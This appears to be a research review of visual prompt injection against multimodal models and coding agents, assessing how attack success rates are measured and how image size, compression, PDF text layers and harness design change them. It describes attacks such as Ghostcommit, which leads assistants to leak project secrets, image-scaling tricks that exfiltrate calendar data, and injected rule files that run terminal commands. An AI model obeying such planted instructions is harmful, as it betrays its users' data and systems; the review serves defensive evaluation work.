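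The best evidence on how the target affects success comes from Ding and colleagues' comparisons. They describe two earlier pixel attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, as succeeding over 90% of the time on commercial systems such as GPT-4o when the aim is to make the model describe a different photo. When they gave the same attacks a sentence as the target, the rates on GPT-4o were 32% and 42%. The model had the same name in both cases, so the harder target probably explains most of the drop, although this team, too, was promoting its own attack. Agent-Attack, which scored 0% in Chen and colleagues' tests, had already scored only 7% on GPT-5 captions and 0% on questions in Ding and colleagues' tests.

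The scoring rule can have an even larger effect. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored one group of text jailbreaks twice. The average success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% when a stricter judge model read the replies. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) similarly argues that published success rates of 60–80% for pixel attacks mix replies that the image merely disturbed with replies that contain what the attacker wanted.

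### Repeating a test with the same settings

Published success rates hold up much better when the second team copies the test conditions as well as the attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published text jailbreaks from the papers, using the original code as well for the 22 that had it. They then matched the dataset, target model, attack settings and, where feasible, the judge. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above.

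Fang and colleagues emphasise that the average difference is only +0.26 points, with higher and lower results cancelling out. That figure is a little flattering, because their system gave a second round of repairs to attacks that came out more than 10 points too low but not to those that came out too high. Still, a typical error of about six points is small compared with CoTTA's 69-point fall between the Gemini models.

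MLCommons, an industry consortium, could not reproduce some of the published success rates when it assembled its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), although it chose the most successful configurations for each attack. One reason it gives is that papers define success differently. Some count any reply without an explicit refusal, while others require a reply that fulfils the harmful request. The other reason is that some of the attacks are several years old, and newer models may resist them better.

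Some publications contain too little information for anyone to repeat them. Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested eight models, but only two with images. GPT-4o followed the injected instruction and Claude 3 partly did. Yeo and Choi say that their early logs were limited, that they partly reconstructed the reported success rates, and that readers should take the rates as indicative. Their results table shows ticks and crosses without the number of attempts. The paper counts a model that merely acknowledges the malicious instruction as a success in one place and as a partial success in another. Its conclusion that image injection was "highly effective" rests on one success and one partial success, and a second team would have no rate to compare its result with.

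### Printed text on the same commercial models

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) also tested printed instructions on the same three commercial models. *Render Before Reading* is about a defence that converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. To measure the defence, they had to count how often models obey instructions in such images. They used seven fixed wordings on two sets of tasks, one with documents from the user and one with the results of tool calls in AgentDojo.

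Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed the printed instruction in either set. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain-language text succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.7 for both goals, and at most 9% of the time on GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instruction in 55.4% of the document cases and 41.5% of the AgentDojo cases, well above the 18% Chen and colleagues found.

Differences in counting may explain part of that gap. In the document tasks, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues counted any call to the right tool as a success, even with the wrong arguments. Their percentages also match whole numbers out of 56, the number of pairs of document task and attacker's goal, which suggests that they counted a pair as a success if any of the seven wordings worked.

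*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different set of documents. A Gemini model obeyed roughly half of the printed instructions that asked it to add something to its answer or change the format, while the other five models stayed below 12%. But when the instruction was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, a Qwen model complied in most cases, and all the commercial models complied at rates near zero.

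In the three teams' tests, fixed printed text rarely works on the OpenAI and Anthropic models and works much more often on Gemini. This ranking is more consistent across teams than the success rate, which for Gemini ranges from 18% to 55%.

### What the 47% measures

Chen and colleagues' own attack, now published too, deserves the same scrutiny. Its 47% success rate on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is the share of goals for which the attack worked at least once in up to 1,600 versions of the added line. The search stopped at the first success.

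The rates for a single attempt are much lower. With one standard line and no rewording, the attack obtained the tool call for 4% of goals on Opus 4.7, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GPT-5.5, it did slightly worse than the plain-language text in the style of VPI-Bench (9%), which also had one attempt. The new attack therefore has a large advantage from the search when its 47% is compared with the rows above it in the table. Successful searches took a median of 17 rounds (roughly 540 versions) on Opus 4.7 and 12 rounds (roughly 380 versions) on GPT-5.5.

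Chen and colleagues do not report sending a winning image to the same model again with the same question. This omission matters because a line that works once in a thousand tries has about a four-in-five chance of succeeding at least once in 1,600 tries. A winning image could work nearly every time or could have worked once by luck.

Their tests of defences offer some indirect evidence. In one test, they showed the images to GPT-5.5 again after adding a warning to the system prompt against tool calls the user had not requested. The attack still succeeded for 46% of goals. If most of the successful images had worked only by chance the first time, the second success rate would have been far lower, so the GPT-5.5 images probably work repeatedly.

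The evidence for Opus 4.7 is weaker. The same warning cut its rate to 8%, and its highest rate in any defence test was 25%, after Chen and colleagues blurred the images. About half of the winning images could evidently succeed a second time, but it is unclear from the tests how many of the others failed because of the blurring and how many had only worked by chance the first time.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested web agents on pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to a malicious page or download. An attacker model revised each pop-up for up to 10 rounds, and the team then ran the selected page three more times to check whether the attack still worked. The attacks worked in about 92% of these new runs, on average across the defences they tested.

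This shows that a search can find attacks that keep working, but the target was easy. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and without any defence they had already fallen for the original pop-ups in about 90% of runs. Luck could therefore add little to the success rate, but it could add far more on Opus 4.7, where the rate without a search was 4%.

### Moving an attack to another model

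Chen and colleagues also tested the images they had optimised against Opus 4.7 on the other two commercial models. The images triggered the tool call for 20% of goals on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their other figure for Gemini, 46%, seems to be a share of the 85 goals that a direct attack on Gemini achieved, rather than of the 47 images that had worked on Opus 4.7. The abstract that Chen, Tsai and colleagues published on Meta's website supports this reading, because it refers to the original success rates on the two target models. If all 39 successes on Gemini came from the 47 images, then 83% of those images worked on Gemini. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.5, 43%, is the same either way, because the direct attacks on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 achieved 47 goals each.

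Even a correct percentage would overstate how much the optimisation carried over to Gemini, because the standard line, with no optimisation, already worked for 32% of goals on that model. A line from a library of earlier successes worked for 75%, so an attacker with that library would have done better with a single attempt than with the images optimised against Opus 4.7. On GPT-5.5, the transferred images succeeded more than three times as often as either kind of unoptimised line (20% against 6%), so some of the optimisation did carry over to that model.

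A different test is more relevant to the expense assistant, because someone who doctors a receipt may know which model the company uses but not what the employee will ask. Chen and colleagues printed each optimised line on another document and sent it to the same model with another question. The attack succeeded for 30% of goals on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini, about two thirds of the original rate for each model.

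Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that attacks transferred between small open-weight models with little loss of effectiveness. Pop-ups they had refined against Qwen3-VL-8B worked in 84–95% of runs on Google's Gemma 4 12B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. A single pop-up, which offered a browser extension, accounted for 69% of the failed runs on the two models. It often failed on Muse Glimmer only because the model pressed a key instead of clicking the button.

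### Adapting an attack to a new target

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can make a new model look much safer than it is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation demonstrated this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, using text injections in AgentDojo. Anthropic's newly upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version did, and the strongest of them succeeded against it in 11% of cases.

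CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one simulated workplace and tested them on held-back tasks, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. Because the test tasks were held back, the 81% doesn't depend on wording that happened to suit particular requests, which is an advantage over Chen and colleagues' 47%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which cover travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

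According to *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for text injections, adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned success rates measured with fixed sets.

| Test | Target | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, text | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Chen and colleagues, images | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4% | 47% |
| Chen and colleagues, images | GPT-5.5 | 6% | 47% |
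| Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, text as images | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 11.9% |
| Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, text as images | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 16.7% |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, pop-ups | Qwen3-VL-8B with the SnapGuard filter | 15.9% | 80.6% |

*The fixed and adapted rates from Zhang, Baroian and colleagues cover different parts of AgentDojo. The last row is for an agent that receives a list of page elements as well as a screenshot.*

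The last row shows that adapting an attack can defeat a defence as well as a model. SnapGuard, a filter that inspects screenshots for signs of an injection, stopped most of the original pop-ups, but most got through after the attacker model revised them in response to the filter's reports. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also ran the openly malicious pop-ups from VPI-Bench, and several defences cut their success rate to nearly zero. A company that tested its filter only with those published images would have concluded that the filter worked.

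Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 47% for adapted attacks on both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while Zhang, Baroian and colleagues measured 12–17%. One reason may be where the image arrives. Chen and colleagues attached it to the user's message, whereas Zhang, Baroian and colleagues put it in a tool result. Chen and colleagues suspected that their attack would be weaker in a tool result, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user, but they did not test this.

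Zhang, Baroian and colleagues also searched for attacks differently, combining two automated methods with 144 hours of work by seven human experts, who cost about $20,000. Each method covered only four models, and the team then replayed every attack on all six models in the comparison. An attack counted only if it worked in the replay, so a lucky success during the search was not enough.

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than fixed ones because a second team has to reproduce the attacker as well as the attack. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write and judge the candidate lines because it was the best attacker among the models that did not refuse. They also added successful wordings to their library during the experiments, so later searches started with more of them than earlier ones. A team that began with the finished library, or used a different attacker model, could get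 a different success rate on the same 100 documents.

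## How do the image and its processing change the result?

An injected line can only work if the model can read it, and the software between the camera and the model often changes how readable the line is. The per-attempt success rate is therefore the rate at which the model reads the line multiplied by the rate at which it follows a line it has read. In the invented receipt test, 85% multiplied by 14% gives the 12% of runs that led to a tool call. Resizing, blur and compression mostly affect the reading rate. A receipt with illegible print produces no successes, which a tester could mistake for resistance.

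A model can read an instruction in an image without following it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) tested this by printing an instruction on a photo of a tiger, asking each model what the picture showed, and separately asking what text was on it. All the models could read the text, including open ones with as few as 3 billion parameters, but only the largest (LLaVA-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4) also followed it. Zhu attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions in general. The paper reports only a tick or a blank for each model, not a success rate, and the models are now old.

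### Text size, blur and rotation

The most detailed measurements come from Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026). The researchers rendered each of 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection as black text on a white 1024-by-1024-pixel image, at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They also tested the 20-pixel versions under ten transformations, counting the undistorted image as one. The only text they sent with each image was a request to follow the instructions in the image.

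This is a jailbreak test, so no benign task competes with the image. Balakrishnan and colleagues switched off the guardrails on the three commercial models, and their judge counted any reply containing information useful for the harmful purpose as a success, even with warnings attached. The percentages therefore don't estimate injection rates, but how they change with size and distortion is still informative, because an injection also depends on the model reading the image.

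| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text, no image | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| 20 pixels, undistorted, distortion tests | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
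| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |

*Share of 1,000 harmful requests that succeeded, in per cent, in the Cisco study.*

The success rate rose steeply as the text grew to about 8 to 10 pixels, the size at which Balakrishnan and colleagues think the models begin to read it reliably. Larger text made little further difference. Changes of colour, moderate noise and lower contrast also had small effects, while heavy blur cut the success rate on every model.

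In Cisco's blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues report that a 30-degree rotation roughly halved the success rate on Claude, Mistral and Qwen, while GPT-4o went from 7.7% to 6.1%. The paper's text describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but its table shows a fall from 18.0% to 8.3%. GPT-4o's small drop is doubtful because the 7.7% comes from the font-size tests. In the distortion tests, its rate on undistorted images was 6.0%, so rotation made almost no difference. Qwen's rate for undistorted 20-pixel text also differs between the two sets of tests, at 48.2% in one and 43.4% in the other. Differences of up to about five points in this study may therefore be noise.

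DeepKeep disagrees with Chen and colleagues over whether instructions work better in an image or as text. The typed-text row allows a comparison for harmful requests. The Cisco results support Chen and colleagues on GPT-4o and Claude, where typed requests succeeded at least twice as often as images, and in some cases several times as often. On Mistral and Qwen, the two rates were fairly close.

The wording of the requests also had a strong effect, which is not visible in these averages. The requests came from four families of jailbreak. On GPT-4o, those from TAP, an automated method, succeeded as images 38.4% of the time. Those from GPTFuzz, another method, never succeeded as images, although half of them worked as typed text. TAP supplied about an eighth of the requests but about two thirds of GPT-4o's successes with images, so a different mix of requests would have given a different rate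 for the same model at the same font size.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a cheap way to predict which renderings work. They used embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a vector, and measured the distance between each image and its request as typed text:

d = ‖ image vector / its length − text vector / its length ‖

The distance between an image's embedding and its text's embedding is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and about 1.41 when they are unrelated. With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 to 1.090 as font size rose from 6 to 28 pixels. Across font sizes, shorter distances went with higher success (r = −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the models). Each correlation was computed from only twelve averages, so it describes average success under a rendering condition, not whether a particular image will work. The relationship also does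 not hold between attack families. The GPTFuzz images were the closest to their texts but never worked on GPT-4o, so the distance is better evidence of legibility than of success.

### Wording, contrast and position

Wording also matters when the text is easy to read. *Image-based Prompt Injection* tested twelve wordings on GPT-4-turbo, each printed in bright purple across the middle of photos. An attempt succeeded if the model produced the attacker's string instead of describing the photo. Success rates across the wordings ranged from 73% to 100%.

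The photo came without user text, so the result shows only that the model could read the line and would follow it when nobody had asked for anything else. Even the ranking of the twelve wordings might change if the user also asked a question, since a wording that works well alone may be easy to ignore next to a clear request.

The researchers then printed the eight best wordings at smaller sizes. The average success rate was zero at the smallest size and 37.9% at the largest, and they treat that largest size as the threshold for reliable injection. But the rate was still climbing at that size, and the same wordings had succeeded in at least 90% of cases when the lettering could be larger, so the rate probably levels off at a larger size.

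Lower contrast hides the text from people but also makes it harder for the model to detect. The paper's best low-contrast version reached 64%, and 18% without its extra brightness. Longer wording raised the rate from 41% to 64% with colour, size and position unchanged.

Zhu measured the effect of contrast when the user asked a real question. LLaVA-Next-72B had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and the attack used a printed line to instruct the model to choose a particular wrong one. Zhu limited how far the attack could change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

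| Largest change to a pixel value | One copy of the line | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.6% | 35.2% | 37.6% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| 32 | 69.4% | 76.6% | 76.4% |

*Share of 500 photos for which the model gave the attacker's answer.*

Each figure is the best result from several font sizes, so a typical image would do worse. The attack worked despite the user's question, but the attacker wanted one of the answers the user had offered. An attack on an expense assistant that was asked about a total would have to make it do something much less expected.

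There is less evidence about position. *Image-based Prompt Injection* reports favouring certain parts of the frame because of earlier trials, but gives no success rates by position. Zhu's program chose the position by looking for areas of even colour, so the results can't show how well the same line would have worked elsewhere.

### The size that reaches the model

A threshold in pixels is only meaningful for the image the model receives. Under OpenAI's published rules, GPT-4o's default setting shrinks a square image to 768 by 768 pixels. If the service Cisco used applied the same rule, 8-pixel text reached GPT-4o as 6-pixel text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have received the same image at full size.

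On an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels, 10-point type is about 18 pixels and 5-point small print about 9.

| Model and setting | Page as received | 10-point type | 5-point type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later, or GPT-6 Astra by default | 1075 × 1520 | 18 pixels | 9 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 924 × 1307 | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |
| GPT-4o by default | 768 × 1085 | 13 pixels | 6 pixels |
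| GPT-6 Astra at its lowest detail level | 362 × 512 | 6 pixels | 3 pixels |

*Calculated from the companies' published resizing rules.*

By Cisco's threshold, which is only a rough guide for other models, the small print would be borderline legible in the first two rows and probably illegible in the others. At the lowest detail level, even ordinary type would be hard to read. A company could reduce the measured attack success rate by choosing that level, but the assistant would also struggle to read the legitimate text on the receipt.

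Upgrading a model can change the size at which it receives an image, even if the settings stay the same. By default, GPT-5.4 shrinks a 3840 by 2160 pixel screenshot to 2048 by 1152, whereas GPT-5.5 keeps it at full size. Text of 14 pixels would shrink to about 7.5 pixels on GPT-5.4. If an injection in such a screenshot failed on GPT-5.4 and worked on GPT-5.5, the cause could be that GPT-5.5 read the text more easily, not that it was less resistant to injection. The name of a detail level doesn't reliably indicate the image size either. OpenAI notes that on GPT-5.4 the low detail level can use more tokens than high.

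Developers can set Anthropic's service to reject images that exceed the model's limits instead of silently resizing them. Testers can use this setting to make sure that an image arrives at its original size. The setting doesn't cover PDF pages, which Anthropic's servers turn into images at sizes the developer doesn't control. The service always rejects oversized screenshots that an agent returns through Anthropic's computer-use and browser tools, so the harness has to shrink them itself.

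Cropping can help the attacker by leaving the injected text larger when the image reaches the model. Suppose an employee photographs a long, narrow receipt. The photo measures 3000 by 4000 pixels, the receipt fills 1000 by 3000 of them, and the injected line is in 30-pixel type. An older Claude model would receive the whole photo at 952 by 1269 pixels, with the line at about 10 pixels. If the harness first cropped the photo to the receipt, the line would arrive at about 16 pixels. However, a crop that cut off the bottom of the receipt could remove the line.

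Compression usually makes text less legible. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after several passes, and advises developers to inspect the images they actually send. A photo that has passed through a messaging app and an expense portal may have been compressed several times. Neither Cisco nor Zhu measured how compression affects injection success, and the closest distortion they tested was blur.

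Some models also divide the image into squares. For GPT-4o, OpenAI counts the 512-pixel squares needed to cover an image, and the A4 page above needs six. A line of print could straddle two squares, but the Cisco tests did not vary the text's position relative to them. Preprocessing can matter more for attacks that alter pixels without using text. When Zhu computed such changes for LLaVA-Next on the original photo, they produced the attacker's answer in 4–5% of cases, compared with 6–13% when Zhu altered the photo after preprocessing.

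### Text that appears only after shrinking

Shrinking an image can also reveal text that is invisible at full size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains how. Software that shrinks an image calculates each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the formula can arrange the old pixels so that the image looks harmless at full size but contains readable text once shrunk.

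The firm demonstrated the attack on Google Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, and on Google Assistant and the Genspark agent. On the command-line tool, a harmless-looking image made the assistant send the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The tool was configured to approve every tool call without asking the user.

Trail of Bits describes demonstrations but gives no success rates. Its post explains why the same image could work on one system and fail on another. The three common shrinking methods need different images, and software libraries implement each method differently. The firm had to send test patterns to each product to work out which method it used. An update to an image library could therefore stop one attack or allow another without any change to the model. The final size also matters, since Zhao and colleagues found a much lower rate at 336 pixels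 than at 64.

Users cannot check such an image by looking at it. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the shrunken one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the version the model receives. It considers both measures weaker than requiring confirmation before sensitive tool calls.

### Documents that arrive as text, pixels or both

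A PDF can have a text layer that software extracts separately from what appears on the page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex each two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when printed. One version also had a sixth problem in its text layer. Howard asked for a worked answer sheet and did not mention the hidden text. Both assistants solved the sixth problem and noted that it came from the text layer, not the printed page. They ignored other hidden instructions, such as one to identify their provider and version.

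Howard ran each assistant once on each version and did not control how it processed the PDF, so the test cannot establish a success rate. It does show that an assistant's behavior can change because of text that does not appear on the page. This was not a visual prompt injection as this report defines it, because the instruction was not in an image.

Services differ in which parts of a file they send to the model. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes turning each page into an image and adding the extracted text. One way of using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service passes on only the text unless the developer enables citations. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, models with vision receive both text and page images from a PDF, but only the text from a Word or PowerPoint file. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, forwards at most eight images from a PDF, and none to a model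 that can't process images. A line added to page nine of a scan could therefore be missing from the request.

| Where the added line is | Text only | Page images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a scanned receipt | Absent | Present | Present once |
| Hidden text layer | Present | Absent | Present once |
| Ordinary text of a digital receipt | Present | Present | Present twice |

*What reaches the model by each route, if the harness does not run its own text recognition.*

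A team that tests with ordinary digital PDFs therefore often measures text injection and image injection together. To test image injection alone, the team can send the page as a picture file, which has no text layer. It should still test the PDFs, because employees will upload them.

### What to record about each image

Testers need enough information to tell whether a changed result comes from the model or from the picture. For each attempt, they should record:

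- the original file, and a copy of the image as the harness sent it, with the dimensions and compression of both;
- the size at which the model received the image, calculated from the provider's rules if the provider doesn't report it, along with the detail setting;
- the exact wording of the added line, its type size in received pixels, and its contrast, angle and position;
- every crop, rotation and conversion, with the name and version of the software that performed it;
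- whether the content arrived as a picture, as extracted text or as both;
- whatever the user typed, including nothing.

They should also check whether the model can read the line. Zhu's separate question about the text on the image is a simple way to do this, and it should be asked in a fresh session so that it can't influence the attack. A model asked about text may find more of it than it would while adding up a receipt, so this check may overestimate how often the model reads the line during the attack. If the model still can't transcribe the line, the failed attack is evidence about legibility. If it transcribes the line every time but never acts on it, the failure is much better evidence of resistance.

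## How much depends on the software around the model?

Running the same model in a different product can change an attack's success rate by tens of percentage points, and the size of the change depends on the model. Few tests show which part of the software is responsible, because most compare whole products.

### Ghostcommit

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, a team of academic security researchers, published Ghostcommit, an attack on AI coding assistants. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attack starts with a pull request, a developer's request to add changes to a software project. Human reviewers, and increasingly AI ones, may check the changes first. The attacker's pull request contains an image with instructions in it and a text file, AGENTS.md, that points to the image. Coding assistants read AGENTS.md to learn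 how a project works. When a developer later gives the assistant an ordinary task, the assistant opens the image and follows the instructions.

The attacker wants the project's secrets, such as passwords and access keys. According to DCOD's *Ghostcommit* (2026), the assistant reads these secrets and writes them into the code in disguised form. Anyone who can see the code and knows how they were disguised can then recover them.

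The researchers split the attack between two files because a simpler version had failed. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged a pull request that asked for the secrets in plain text. In the split version, the text file only tells the assistant to take a build setting from the image. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists ASSET's own disclosure under the title "We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it." If that title is accurate, the reviewing model couldn't judge the image because its harness never showed it the image.

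The researchers also tried the attack on Claude Sonnet in three coding products. In Cursor and Google's Antigravity, the model followed the instructions and recorded the secrets. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, it detected the malicious instruction and explicitly refused.

### What one attack can establish

DCOD concludes that resistance to Ghostcommit depends on the harness and not on the model. The tests support the claim about the harness, because the outcome changed when the same model ran in a different product. To show that the model doesn't matter, the researchers would have to test different models in one product and get the same outcome each time.

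Claude Code's explicit refusal shows that it did not merely skip the image, as the AI reviewers apparently did. Something in Claude Code made the model, or a filter, treat the instruction differently, possibly the system prompt or the authority the harness gives to AGENTS.md. Anthropic also trains Claude Sonnet, so the model may have had more practice in Claude Code than in competitors' products. DCOD names the model only as Claude Sonnet, so a difference in version or reasoning settings could also have contributed.

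The number of times the researchers ran each combination also matters. If Claude Code refused in ten runs out of ten, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, the rate at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05. If Cursor complied in all ten, the same calculation gives a true rate of at least 74%. Ten runs each would therefore be enough to show that the two products differ on this attack, but not that Claude Code is safe from it. More runs of the same image would narrow these ranges but wouldn't show how the products handle other images.

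Ghostcommit also tests more than image handling, since its AGENTS.md file sends the assistant to the picture and makes the request look like part of the project. DCOD doesn't describe a run with the image alone. A harness that gave less authority to AGENTS.md might have stopped the attack without handling images any better.

### Two models in two coding editors

In a larger, text-only test, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Your AI, My Shell*, 2025) varied both the model and the product. They wrote 314 malicious instructions, each asking for a particular terminal command, such as one that lists stored passwords or creates a new user account. They put each instruction in a coding rule file, which developers often download to tell an assistant how to write code for a project. They then asked the assistant to tidy up the project's code according to the rules, and logged the commands it ran.

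| Editor | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Editor chooses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 69.1% | 76.8% | 83.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 52.2% | 41.1% | Not available |

*Share of 314 instructions that succeeded on one TypeScript project, with one run each.*

Moving from Copilot to Cursor raised the attack success rate by 17 points with Claude and 36 points with Gemini. Within one editor, the two models differed by only 8 to 11 points. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so testing in only one editor would have given the wrong impression of which model is safer in general.

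The automatic check was lenient, counting an attack as successful if the assistant executed a command that partly matched the one the attacker wanted. When two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand, they found that the automatic verdict was correct in 99.1% and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the malicious action. Each run had a limit of 180 seconds, which could make a slower editor look safer by cutting off attacks in progress. That probably explains little of the gap, because the assistants ran at least one command in 74–89% of runs for every combination.

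Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reuse these results in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They emphasise that success rates ranged from 41% to 84% across all the tools and models, and conclude that the flaw lies in the basic design of coding assistants, which take in trusted and untrusted text as one stream. Their data support the claim that no combination of tool and model was safe, but not the further impression that the choice of tool makes little difference, since the highest rate is twice the lowest.

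The evidence for the editors' effect is also limited, because the comparison used a single project and Cursor's rate varied from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects tested. That spread is as wide as the gap between the editors when running Claude. The versions tested date from mid-2025. The instructions were all text in files that assistants are supposed to obey, so the rates are weak evidence of how assistants handle receipts.

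Whether the harness or the model matters more also depends on which harnesses and models a test includes. This test compared two leading models that were fairly similar, whereas the 13 models in the public competition differed far more.

### Text that needed an image

Ghostcommit used text and an image together. Chen and colleagues measured what an image adds to a text attack, using a simulation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can be connected to chat services such as Discord. The attacker is an untrusted member of a Discord channel who messages the agent. OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in outside content, and the harness wraps each untrusted message in another warning.

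Across 100 variants of the same goal, the attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files with a sentence permitting something its owner had not allowed, such as running commands from a certain web address. An attack succeeded only if the model issued the exact tool call and produced no other output, so that nobody in the channel would notice.

| Model | Text alone | Text with an image |
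|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

*Share of 100 goals achieved after an adaptive search, in the simulated OpenClaw agent.*

The text attack failed even though another AI model revised the message for up to 1,600 steps and built up long imaginary conversations to gain the agent's trust. For the combined attack, Chen and colleagues used a simpler, fixed message that made what followed look as if it came from the agent's owner. They then optimised the image.

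A company that tested such an agent on GPT-5.5 with only text attacks would have measured a 0% success rate and might have concluded that its warnings worked. The result gives some support to DeepKeep's claim that images can succeed where text fails. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the image without the message in this agent, so the 90% success rate applies to the two together. They also didn't remove OpenClaw's warnings, so the 0% could be due to the warnings or to GPT-5.5's own resistance to text attacks.

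Both columns measure success after a long search, not the chance that a single message works. Chen and colleagues also sent one of the images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got it to download and run a malicious script. The attack can therefore work outside the simulation, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often.

### The system prompt

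All these tests compare whole products or whole attacks, but a company that wants to protect its expense assistant also needs to know which part of the harness to change.

The best evidence on a single part of the software around the model concerns the system prompt. Chen and colleagues showed the images from their document test to the same models again, with one protection added at a time.

| Protection added | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
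|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| System prompt: treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| System prompt: call only tools the user requested | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Second model extracts the text and removes injections | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Extracted text unfiltered, but marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

*Tool-call goals achieved, in per cent of 100 goals.*

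Adding a sentence or two to the system prompt cut the attack success rate from 85% to 14% for Gemini and from 47% to 11% for Opus, but only to 36% for GPT-5.5. Gemini was the most vulnerable of the three models without protection, but GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable with either system prompt. A harness change that works well on one model can do almost nothing on another, so a company that switches models should repeat its tests even if it keeps the same system prompt.

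The reductions may be somewhat overstated because some of the original images may have worked only by luck. Chen and colleagues also did not let the attacker adapt to the new prompts, and adapting would probably have raised the success rates again.

### Trust in files

Coding assistants treat some files, such as AGENTS.md and Cursor's rule files, as instructions and others as material to work on. An attacker who can change an instruction file therefore has an advantage.

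In a small test on Cursor, Liu and colleagues kept 20 malicious instructions in the rule file and varied the user's request. Between 17 and 19 of them worked with each of five requests, even when the user only asked the assistant to rewrite the project's README file. The harness let the assistant find the rule file without the user mentioning it. But putting the instructions in a trusted file was not enough. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the framing that made the command look like a required step, none of the 20 worked in one version and only one worked in another.

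None of these studies isolated the effect of trust, which would require putting the same wording in a rule file and in an ordinary document and comparing the attack success rates. The gap described earlier between images in tool results and images in the user's message doesn't isolate it either, because the two teams searched for attacks differently.

Assistants also trust files that no one has checked. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 downloadable "skills", text files of instructions that an agent follows to do a task. The security company Snyk ran the scan and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. An expense assistant would face a similar risk if it treated an uploaded policy document as instructions.

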